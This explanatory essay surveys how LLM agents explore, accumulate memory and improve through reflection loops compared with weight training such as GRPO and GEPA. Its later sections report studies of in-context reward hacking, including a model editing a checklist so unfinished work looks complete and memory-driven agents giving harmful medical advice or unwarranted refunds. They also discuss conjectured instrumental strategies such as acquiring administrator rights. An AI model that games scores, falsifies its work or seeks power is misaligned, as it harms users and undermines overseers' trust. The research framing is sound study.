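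The third source is an instruction to do something different. This steers the model away from its past attempts but doesn't indicate which new action to test. In the cooking game, a prompt that encouraged exploration raised Llama-3.1-8B's score slightly, to 43.1 per cent, but lowered Mistral Small's from 62.3 to 50.6. When rewards are noisy, such an instruction can also lead the model to abandon a good action because it failed once.

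When a Reflexion note rules out a failed plan, the agent explores by elimination, guided by evidence rather than at random. This is efficient in the simulated kitchen, where a command that failed once will usually fail again in the same situation. But it can discard a good action when outcomes depend on chance, as in the three-strategy example. Models also don't always avoid what they have ruled out, even within a single chain of reasoning. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed solutions to AIME problems by models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models often resumed from a point they had already found to be wrong, though the larger ones did so less.

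Some loops keep a population of prompts, such as OPRO's list of 20 instructions or GEPA's pool, so one bad revision doesn't displace all the other strategies. But OPRO drops an instruction that scores badly by chance and never tests it again, whereas UCB would eventually retry it.

### Reflexion in an online shop

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 requests in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. They stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement. Its notes were unhelpful, and it did not significantly outperform the agent without them. They conclude that Reflexion can't solve tasks that require "a significant amount of diversity and exploration".

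They say the results differ from those on the household tasks because the agent can see the permissible actions there and doesn't have to invent them. In HotpotQA the agent has to write search queries, as it does in the shop, but they say Wikipedia offers more varied articles and tolerates less precise queries. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by supplying a list of alternative queries. Poor diagnosis could also account for the result. If a note gives the wrong reason for a bad purchase, more varied searches may not help much.

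*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) tested Reflexion on a task that isolates exploration better. The agent swims in a river with three positions and has six steps per attempt. Swimming downstream from the starting position earns a reward of 0.005 per step. Swimming upstream succeeds only 35 per cent of the time, but the reward at the far end is 1. Reflexion stopped trying to swim upstream after failed attempts and took the small reward instead.

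At these odds, an agent that always swims upstream reaches the far end with at least one step left in about 55 per cent of its attempts. Staying downstream earns at most 0.03 per attempt, so swimming upstream earns far more even though it fails almost half the time. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger o1-mini made little difference to Reflexion.

### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether models explore without reflections. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, mostly for 100 rounds, the five-button task that Gurjar and colleagues later gave to Llama. The prompt described the task and listed the presses and payouts so far. They varied five features of the prompt to make 32 designs and tried a representative selection on GPT-4.

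With the basic prompt, GPT-4 either found the best button quickly and stayed with it or hardly ever pressed it. In a test of 500 rounds, more than 60 per cent of the runs ended in a *suffix failure*, in which the agent never presses the best button again after some early point. As in the two-button example, more rounds can't fix this. When the prompt asked for a probability for each button, GPT-4 had the opposite problem and pressed all the buttons about equally often until the end.

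Only one combination of model and prompt avoided both failures. GPT-4 succeeded with a prompt that hinted at balancing exploration and exploitation, summarized the number of presses and average reward for each button, and told the model to reason before answering. The program computed the summary, but GPT-4 chose when to explore. The temperature was zero, so the variety in its choices didn't come from random sampling.

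Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider the summary essential because, without it, a model may make arithmetic errors or fail to realise that it should add up the results. They tested the summary against a raw history, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each. Suffix failures occurred in one run with the summary (3 per cent) and five without it (12 per cent). These are too few to be confident that the summary made the difference, and the version without it had the higher median reward. The evidence for why one prompt succeeded is therefore much weaker than the evidence that most failed.

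GPT-4 did well with most prompts on an easier task with four buttons, where the best button paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. But an agent that always presses the button with the best average payout so far also does quite well on this task, so success on it is weak evidence of exploration.

### Newer models on similar tests

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) adapted the successful prompt for three newer models and a choice of three actions. They also varied the names of the actions. Some were random strings such as "f4tjo5", while others were ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", which either matched the rewards or had the top and bottom swapped. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always the best action) to 1 (always the worst).

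| | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen3 and Gemini did as well as UCB. But these rewards had no noise, so an agent could identify the best action by trying each one once, and the program again supplied the averages. With swapped ranks, Qwen3 and OLMo did worse than random choice, which would give a regret of 0.5. In the clothing recommendation task, OLMo's regret with swapped ranks was 1.00, which means it chose the worst action almost every time.

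The models also explored much more after a negative reward than after an equivalent positive one. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models compare rewards with a scale learned from their training text. This prior knowledge may lead a model that receives 25 points to repeat the same action and never discover that another gives 75.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested stronger models on a harder search. The agent looks for the best of 160,000 four-letter codes, each standing for a protein variant. It gets 60 measurements, in rounds of four, and can use each one to test a new code or remeasure an old one. The measurements have a typical error of about 7 per cent. Most codes don't work at all, and the program rejects them. At the end, the agent nominates one code.

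For comparison, a simple scripted rule re-tests its best code a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries codes that differ from it by one letter. The table covers two sets of codes, one artificial and one with data from a real protein, GB1. The best possible value is 8.76 in both.

| | Repeats, artificial (%) | Final value, artificial | Repeats, GB1 (%) | Final value, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
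| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9 | 7.62 | 63.3 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 7.70 | 91.9 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0 | 7.76 | 96.0 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1 | 7.67 | 19.4 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 7.69 | 11.1 | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 23.8 | 7.87 | 0.9 | 6.09 |

All five models did worse than the scripted rule on the artificial codes, but the differences are small, and Karim and Keon chose the rule's number of repeats after seeing which setting worked best. On GB1 the differences are much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested on average only 3.9 and 2.4 different codes with their 60 measurements. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the rule, but that lead is uncertain.

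On the artificial codes, the three models that repeated most spent half to nearly all their measurements on repeats even when the readings were exact, so caution about noise doesn't explain the repeats. A running summary of the results changed their share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried codes reduced that share in all three, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the scripted rule and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem and often nominated a code after a single lucky reading.

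A summary may be enough when the prompt already lists all the options, as with the five buttons. When the agent has to come up with its own options, such as search queries in WebShop, a lack of new ideas can be the bigger obstacle. The list of untried codes removes this obstacle by doing part of the search for the model.

### Carrying out an exploration algorithm with a language model

Arumugam and Griffiths take a proven exploration algorithm and have language models carry out its steps. The algorithm is *posterior sampling*, which extends Thompson sampling from buttons to whole environments. It starts with a text that describes what the agent knows about the environment and how uncertain it is. Each attempt then has three stages:

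1. One model reads the text and writes a single hypothesis that is consistent with it. In the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a candidate for the hidden word.
2. A second model takes the actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
3. After the attempt, a third model updates the text with what happened.

The agent explores because it draws a new hypothesis for every attempt; none of the prompts contains an instruction to explore. Its guesses vary while many words are still possible and converge as the evidence rules words out.

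Posterior sampling had lower regret than Reflexion and two other agents in Wordle and in a game of finding a three-digit code in eight attempts. In both games the agent learns after each letter or digit whether it was right, so credit assignment isn't an obstacle. Reflexion's early notes gave only general advice to try untested letters or digits, and became specific once little uncertainty was left. In Wordle, the best rival agent did not significantly outperform posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when the rival used a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

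The model still has to perform each step properly. With five buttons and a sampling temperature of 1 or less, the first model often hypothesized that the most successful button so far was the best, so the agent hardly explored. At a temperature of 1.2, the agent had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling, though the comparison used only 20 runs. In the river task, the method failed with GPT-4o but matched the conventional algorithm with o1-mini. The problems returned with a longer river because the model planned poorly when outcomes depended on chance.

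Posterior sampling also needs the truth to be among its hypotheses. In a customer-service task, a model listed possible causes of a customer's problem and their probabilities, but the list sometimes lacked the true cause. Even so, the other agents did no better than posterior sampling. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the true solution was on the list, posterior sampling did far better than the other agents. That guarantee is a substantial hint, much like the list of untried codes.

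Other designs leave even less of the exploration to the model. Gurjar and colleagues describe OLIVIA, in which a version of UCB chooses a frozen agent's actions. Preparing the history is a milder form of help. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Park and colleagues got GPT-4 and GPT-4o to explore the five buttons successfully by weighting the past results before showing them to the model, and that both failed without the weighting. They also warn that averages are of little use when the agent has so many actions that it tries each only a few times. Someone would then have to design a statistical model of the rewards for the program to use.

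### Training a model to explore

Exploration can also come from earlier training of the model's weights. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite studies that trained transformers on the records of other learning algorithms, and theoretical work showing that such transformers can carry out Thompson sampling and UCB.

Gurjar and colleagues summarise three ways to improve exploration in language models. In EVOLvE, Nie and colleagues teach a model to imitate classical exploration algorithms, and fine-tuning its weights worked better than putting examples in the prompt. Schmied and colleagues use reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning to make its choices less greedy. Tajwar and colleagues train models directly to explore and adapt. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the methods in EVOLvE improved exploration but weren't competitive with the standard algorithms.

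An exploratory attempt often earns no reward itself, so training that scores each attempt separately will discourage exploration. To encourage it, training has to score a series of attempts together, so that a failed first attempt gets credit for the information that made the third one succeed.

A model trained in this way explores with frozen weights, but it acquired the ability through gradient training. The same was true of the attention layer that Yu and colleagues trained to copy a teacher algorithm. With posterior sampling, by contrast, the program specifies how to explore, and the model needs only general skills such as proposing a word that fits the clues.

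## What an accumulating memory keeps and reinforces

Exploration helps little if the agent loses what it finds. Reflexion discards its notes when a task ends, but other loops carry lessons from one task to the next. These loops need rules for what to write down, retrieve, merge and delete, and the rules determine which behaviour becomes more common over time.

### From retries to lessons

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, extended Reflexion from one task to many. The agent first practises on a set of training tasks, retrying after failures as in Reflexion, and stores every attempt. Its memory then follows four rules:

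- *Write.* A model compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for patterns in successes from several tasks, and adds general insights to a list.
- *Retrieve.* On a new task, the agent reads the whole list, together with its successful attempts at the most similar tasks.
- *Merge.* The model can edit an existing insight, or vote for or against it.
- *Delete.* A new insight starts with a count of two. An edit or a vote in favour adds one, and a vote against subtracts one. The program removes the insight when its count reaches zero.

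The agent then tried a set of tasks it hadn't practised on, with one attempt at each. It solved 59 per cent of household tasks, compared with 40 per cent without the memory, and 39 per cent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 28 per cent. Reflexion needed three retries to reach 54 per cent on the household tasks and 40 per cent on HotpotQA. One insight was that, when looking for an item, the agent should consider what it is normally used for. The agent then went straight to the stove to find a pan.

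This is policy improvement on fresh tasks, and it depended on experience, since insights drawn only from the worked examples in the prompt gave no advantage. Part of the gain may come from GPT-4, which wrote the insights for an agent built on GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 wrote them instead, the HotpotQA score rose only to 32 per cent. Adding Reflexion's notes to the material for the insights lowered the score from 39 to 29 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the notes contained invented details.

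*Voyager* (2023) introduced a different kind of memory for an agent that plays Minecraft. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes the design, one model chooses the next task, another writes a program to carry it out, and a third, the critic, checks whether the program worked. The agent retries failed tasks with the critic's feedback. Successful programs go into a skill library, where later programs can build on them.

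*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent design, and one of the frameworks in which corrupting the lessons made little difference. A model judges each finished attempt without an answer key, then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. The program adds the new lessons to the memory without merging or deleting any. Before a new task, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks.

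On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, the memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent, and raised the rates of two other models by 7.2 and 4.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix faults in real software, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 54.0 to 57.4 per cent. Learning from failures as well as successes added about 3 points on the shopping tasks, which is only about six more tasks solved out of fewer than 200.

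The judge was right 72.7 per cent of the time on those shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues replaced its verdicts with simulated ones of varying accuracy. Success rates were similar for accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, and highest when the verdicts were perfect. They conclude that the method is robust to a noisy judge. But the result could also mean that the verdicts have little influence on what the lessons contain, which the corruption experiments also suggest.

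*MemRL* (2026) uses the reward more directly. The model again stays frozen, but the program estimates a utility for each stored experience by trial and error and uses it to decide what to retrieve. The program therefore learns values much as ordinary reinforcement learning does, but for memories instead of actions.

### Variation, scoring and retention

When a program retrieves memories, the text that shapes the policy depends on the situation. If D is the whole memory and R(D, s) is what the program retrieves from it in situation s, the policy is

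π_D(a|s) = M(a | R(D, s), s)

Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) interpret their system's memory of past errors this way in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*. A stronger model writes the corrections, and the program stores only those with correct answers.

Keeping only the attempts that an evaluator scores well turns the memory into a selection process, because the agent's attempts vary and it imitates the ones that were kept. Suppose a customer-service agent can either investigate a complaint, which earns a good rating 60 per cent of the time, or refund the customer immediately, which earns one 90 per cent of the time. At first, 10 per cent of the stored cases are immediate refunds. For each new complaint the agent copies a stored case at random, and every evening the program replaces the memory with that day's well-rated cases.

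The odds of an immediate refund then grow by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 each day. Refunds make up 14 per cent of the memory after one day, 56 per cent after six and 86 per cent after ten. This growth does not require the model to receive any ratings or infer why refunds do well.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same shift. If a softmax policy added 1.35 times each action's average reward to that action's logit every day, the odds would also grow by a factor of about 1.5. In both cases the reward determines the direction of the change, so reversing the ratings would make refunds rarer.

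Two differences remain. If the last record of a strategy disappears, the agent must reinvent it to use it again, whereas a softmax policy always has some probability of trying it. The program also scores whole attempts, so a useless or harmful step stays in memory if the rest of the attempt succeeds. Sutton and Barto make a similar objection to evolutionary methods.

The process differs from biological evolution in its source of variation. Mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, but a model writes lessons that it predicts will be useful. This can speed up the search, and it also lets the model's priors affect what enters the memory.

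Some memory systems don't select entries by reward. ReasoningBank keeps lessons from both successful and failed attempts and retrieves them by similarity. ExpeL removes insights based on the model's votes, which don't measure whether agents do better with a given insight. Voyager and MemRL come closer to selecting by reward.

### How experience spreads, and errors with it

This kind of selection works only if the agent copies what it retrieves. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans the path of a car, and one identifies types of attack in network traffic. For each new task, the agent retrieves the most similar past tasks and its outputs on them as examples. The more the new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more the agent's output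 resembled the old outputs, an effect the researchers call *experience following*.

They then compared four rules for adding attempts to the memory:

| What the program adds | Hospital records, accuracy (%) | Driving, success rate (%) | Network attacks, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
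| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On hospital records and driving, storing every attempt made the agent worse than storing no new memories, while storing only correct attempts made it much better. The differences on network attacks were small. The program checks each attempt against the correct answer only after the agent has finished, and each task is new to the agent, so the criticism of Reflexion's HotpotQA results doesn't apply. The gain is a real policy improvement, and it comes from a pass/fail reward that the program uses only to decide which attempts to keep and never shows to the model.

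To see how errors spread, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent, replacing its own path with the correct one in every retrieved example. When the memory stored every attempt, or only those a language model approved, the agent fell further behind the version with corrected examples as the run went on. When the memory stored only attempts close enough to the correct path, the agent caught up and, after about 2,000 tasks, did slightly better.

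Copying alone would only preserve the existing error rate. Errors accumulate because an agent that copies a wrong answer usually stays wrong, whereas an agent that copies a right one can still make a new mistake. Suppose the agent copies a stored answer 80 per cent of the time and otherwise works from scratch, with a 30 per cent error rate. Copying a wrong answer always fails, and copying a right one fails 10 per cent of the time. If the program stores everything, the long-run error rate w satisfies

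w = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (w + 0.1 × (1 − w))

which gives w = 0.5. The agent ends up worse than if it had no memory. If the program stores only right answers, the error rate is 14 per cent.

Deleting records from memory can also help. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a record if, after the agent has used it several times, the average score on those tasks is too low. This average resembles a Monte Carlo estimate of an action's value, where the action is retrieving that record. When outputs were scored against the correct answers, the rule raised accuracy on hospital records from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent. Adding a second rule that deletes rarely used records brought accuracy to 42.9 per cent with only 248 records in memory, compared with 1,012 without deletion. But when a language model did the scoring, the first rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent.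 A faulty evaluator therefore harms the memory both by letting in bad records and by removing good ones.

A record can also be correct when the agent stores it and become wrong later. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents on tasks that depend on an earlier task. Without the earlier experience, they succeed in 3 to 10 per cent of cases. Valid experience raises this rate, but much of the gain disappears if the experience is out of date. This happens whether agents keep the experience in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script.

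In 95 to 100 per cent of the runs with out-of-date experience, the agents carried over the right content, such as the participants. But 60 to 73 per cent of the memory files also recorded a field or value from the old version. The useful and obsolete information came from the same record, so deleting that record would have removed both. Agents with notes still lost less than agents with the whole conversation, and they searched the documentation more often (in 24 to 34 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent).

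### Whether long-running agents improve

Results from longer runs are mixed. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol at first benefited from ReasoningBank and from an older memory of successful routines, but with either one it eventually did worse than without memory, even as the memories kept growing. After 400 tasks, the paper's own method reached 86 per cent on early tasks and 82 per cent on unseen ones, 24 and 22 points above the best rival memory. The method's developers, who had an interest in this comparison, suggest that the older methods may have made useful experience harder to find or repeatedly retrieved misleading experience.

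*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) reports more favourable results. Across 20 models and 18 environments, performance rose as agents accumulated experience and stayed low without it. It dropped when the environment changed, then recovered. Memory therefore doesn't have to make an agent worse, and an agent can revise what has become obsolete.

An average can also hide losses. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent did better with accumulated experience in 10 of 24 series of tasks, the same in six and worse in eight, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. Another agent improved in 19 of 20 series at the benchmark's first level, but in only eight of 24 at the second, where it got worse in 13.

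*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) attributes such forgetting to the objective. If each update minimises only the loss on the current tasks, nothing protects performance on earlier ones, as in naive weight training. Freezing the weights protects what the model knew at the start, but not what it has learned since.

### Raising the score without serving the purpose

The evaluator mistakes discussed so far have been random or careless. A loop can do more harm if some behaviour reliably earns a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. *In-context reward hacking* means raising the measured score during a loop in ways that don't serve the intended aim, or that harm it.

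Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One copy of a model edited a college application essay, and another copy judged it, giving written feedback and a score from 1 to 10. They ran this loop for five rounds on each of 23 human-written essays. Three trained readers scored each version using the same criteria, without knowing the essay's history. A third copy, the *offline* judge, scored essays individually without seeing the earlier rounds.

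With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop gave the revised essays much higher scores than the human readers did, although the two had scored the originals similarly. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores showed steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller with GPT-4.

The gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of past rounds, and was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge, as copies of the same model, share weaknesses, so the author drifts towards essays that both wrongly consider good. But the offline judge had the same weights and still agreed with the human readers. The conversation seems to have made the judge in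 the loop more generous, which is a different problem from an author learning to exploit a fixed flaw.

Pan and colleagues also describe a 2024 study of feedback loops led by a different Pan. In that study, a model revised Twitter posts to increase engagement, as measured by simulated readers. The engagement score did rise, but the posts also became more toxic, a harm the score didn't measure.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reflection can lead a model to cheat. In one task, the model can earn the reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looks complete. After a low score, the model sees its reward, reflects on how to do better and tries again, with the earlier attempts and reflections still in its context.

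GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 independent attempts, but it cheated in 2 per cent of 512 runs with reflection. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, because even at ten attempts per run, the reflection runs made only about half as many attempts in total. More capable models cheated more often, in up to 97 per cent of runs, and after fewer reflections.

However, these tasks reward only cheating, so the model could infer from each low score that its honest answer wasn't good enough. The experiment shows that a loop can find a dishonest strategy that the model would almost never use otherwise, but not how often this happens when honest work is also rewarded. It also has no condition in which the model reflects without seeing a reward, so the instruction to improve may have contributed to the cheating. In the most extreme task, which involved editing the code that calculates the reward,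 the loop never produced cheating by itself.

In these experiments, the harmful strategy developed within one context. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied memories that carry over from one context to another. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received invented records of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, with the feedback on each case. In one medical case, the agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models did what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memory, none of the models did this.

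The researchers wrote these memories by hand, but they also let a customer-service agent build its own over 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test queries was stable until round 60 and then suddenly deteriorated. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then associated refunds with good ratings. The model generalised from this one success, whereas the change in the earlier arithmetic example took days of copying. A single run with so few test queries doesn't show how common such jumps are.

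Useful lessons can also have side effects. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of software repair, then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The repair tasks didn't reward harmful code. The strategies may have encouraged the agent to complete every task, or any long text about coding may weaken refusals. Repeating the test with coding advice that the agent hadn't learned from experience would help to separate these explanations.

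*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a similar decline under repeated feedback. In its experiments, initially aligned models moved towards unaligned behaviour as deviations earned high rewards, and in groups of agents this behaviour could spread by imitation.

### Whether the model has to know about the reward

These experiments raise the question of whether such an agent aims for high scores or has only picked up habits that earned them. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes this distinction for ordinary reinforcement learning. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In the kitchen, such an agent would choose getting the passing mark without chilling the tomato over chilling it without getting the mark.

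REINFORCE uses the reward only to update the weights, so the model may never receive it as input or represent it. Turner therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that training on a reward produces an agent that aims at the reward. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE.

The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is clearest in algorithms that plan, such as the in-context policy iteration of Brooks and colleagues, which pursues reward by design because it chooses actions by their predicted reward. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that learning from feedback and acting on goals are separate processes if an agent's training ends before deployment,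 but an agent that keeps learning does both at once. An agent with a growing memory is one that keeps learning.

Turner's argument does apply to a loop in which the reward only determines which attempts are kept. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, the program kept successful attempts and the model copied them. The model could learn to answer questions about hospital records this way even if nothing in its input indicated that its answers were being scored.

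It doesn't apply so easily when the model reads the reward. OPRO prompts the model for a solution with a higher score, and McKee-Reid prompts it to reflect on a low one. The model can then work out what the evaluator measures and aim for it directly. It can propose cheating in a reflection before it has ever cheated, whereas a weight update can reinforce cheating only after it has happened.

Still, a model that knows about the reward doesn't necessarily pursue it. The small models that Kwon and colleagues tested mostly ignored the rewards in their context. When a model does pursue a score, it may just be doing what the prompt asks. Turner's definition suggests testing this by offering the agent one action that completes the task without reward and another that earns the reward without completing the task. The checklist task can't show which the agent would choose, because it offered no honest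 way to finish the work.

### Strategies and goals that outlast a task

An *instrumental strategy*, such as gaining access to more systems, hiding a failure or preventing someone from cancelling a task, helps with many different aims. Memories could plausibly favour such strategies. A lesson such as "request administrator rights before starting" could raise scores on many unrelated tasks, so it has more chances to be reinforced than a lesson that helps with only one kind of task. ExpeL also prompts the model for rules that apply generally. If the evaluator ignores the downsides of extra access, the program would keep the lesson about administrator rights whether or not the model wanted power.

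This pressure does not necessarily lead to harmful behavior. Most general lessons, such as checking that a search has returned all its results, are harmless. The model's original training may also lead it to reject a harmful lesson, though the falling refusal rate shows that this protection can weaken.

Memory could also extend how long an agent pursues a goal. A frozen model with an empty context has no record of its earlier tasks, so it can continue a plan from one of them only if something outside its weights, such as a memory, preserves the plan. Besides lessons like "the backup account was useful for this transfer," a memory can hold standing aims like "keep the backup account open for later tasks," and every future copy of the agent that retrieves such an aim may act on it. An agent could in principle write such a note for a legitimate reason and later follow it against the user's wishes.

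The experiments support only part of this. Agents have copied stored behaviour, including errors, and have favoured actions with good past ratings even when these went against the interests of the people they served. Reflecting on a low score has also led models to find ways to cheat. But McKee-Reid's runs ended at the first success, so the model had no later task in which to reuse the strategy, and the refund rule concerned only one type of work. Neither experiment shows an agent storing a broadly useful strategy for gaining power, or preserving a goal of its own from one task to the next. Those remain conjectures, and might become more or less likely as models become more capable.

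### What reading and deleting can fix

A text memory is easier to correct than a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues point out that people can inspect ExpeL's insights and stored attempts and change or remove harmful ones, which is hard to do with a fine-tuned model. Restoring the old text also restores the old policy exactly, because the weights never changed. When Shao and colleagues removed the memory in their hand-written cases, the unsafe behaviour disappeared completely.

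But someone has to recognise the harmful entry first. "Offer a refund to an unhappy customer" looks like good service, and strategies for repairing software don't seem likely to lead an agent to write harmful code. Automatic deletion won't catch such entries if it relies on the same score. The rule that removes records with poor average results would keep the refund cases, because their ratings are high.

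Deleting a bad record also leaves in place any imitations of it that the agent has produced and the program has stored. To find them, the program would have to log which records influenced each new one, and even then it couldn't easily tell whether the agent had relied on a record or only read it. Deleting everything would remove the imitations, but the agent needs earlier experience and succeeds only 3 to 10 per cent of the time without it.

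A milder remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are for reference and that it must decide independently. Shao and colleagues found that this instruction reduced unsafe choices in the hand-written cases from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent on average, and raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. The agent still behaved less safely than it had without memory.

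## Reflection loops compared with training the weights

A lesson in the context is lost when the text is removed. Training the weights makes a lasting change but usually takes many more attempts. Several teams have compared the two approaches on the same tasks, mostly training with a policy-gradient method called GRPO.

### GRPO

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from the 2024 DeepSeekMath project. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program gives each one a reward. The advantage of answer i is

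A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. This resembles REINFORCE with a baseline, except that the baseline comes from other answers to the same question, so GRPO doesn't need to learn a value function. To keep training stable, GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model.

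*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives a simpler formula for pass/fail rewards. If q is the share of correct answers in the group, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each wrong one −√(q/(1 − q)). With two correct answers out of eight, these are about 1.73 and −0.58. With six correct, they are about 0.58 and −1.73, so each answer with the rarer result counts more. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, even those in a good step of a failed attempt.

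### How GEPA searches for a prompt

The best-known comparison with GRPO comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. GEPA (for "Genetic-Pareto") improves the prompts of a frozen model. It can handle systems with several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for answering from the results. The program sets aside some training tasks for reflection and others for validation, and starts with a pool that contains only the original prompts. Each round then works as follows:

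1. The program picks a candidate from the pool, favouring candidates that hold the top score on many validation tasks.
2. It runs the candidate on a small batch of reflection tasks and records the trajectories, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as error messages from a compiler.
3. A model reads this record, works out what went right or wrong, and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. The program runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score hasn't improved, it discards the new version.
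5. Otherwise it adds the new version to the pool and scores it on all the validation tasks.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

The selection rule in step 1 drops a candidate if another does at least as well on every validation task and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the *Pareto set*. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves only task 1. The program drops C because A solves task 1 and two others. It keeps B despite its low average because B may contain a lesson that A lacks. It picks A three times as often as B.

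This exploration improved the results. With Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3. A version that always revised the prompt with the best average score reached only 54.9 and tended to get stuck refining one early success.

The prompts that GEPA finds can be specific. One prompt for a second web search began as a single sentence that named the inputs and the output. The final version explains that the first search usually covers only one part of the question and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first search returns the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for that region.

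### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 attempts on each of six benchmarks. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on test questions and the total number of attempts GEPA used.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
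| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and about 6 points higher on average. The paper's headline claim of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, and counts only the 678 attempts GEPA made before it found its best prompt. The search continued after that, because nobody could know that it wouldn't find a better one. Over the whole search, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO. Most of GEPA's attempts were used for validation. It had reflected on only 79 to 737 attempts, depending on the benchmark, by the time it found its best prompt.

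GRPO did surprisingly badly on some of these tasks, gaining one point on HotpotQA and losing one on IFBench, so part of GEPA's lead may reflect a weak training run. The main runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, although Agrawal and colleagues report similar results from training all the weights. On AIME 2025, GRPO's lead of 6 points amounts to fewer than two of the competition's 30 problems.

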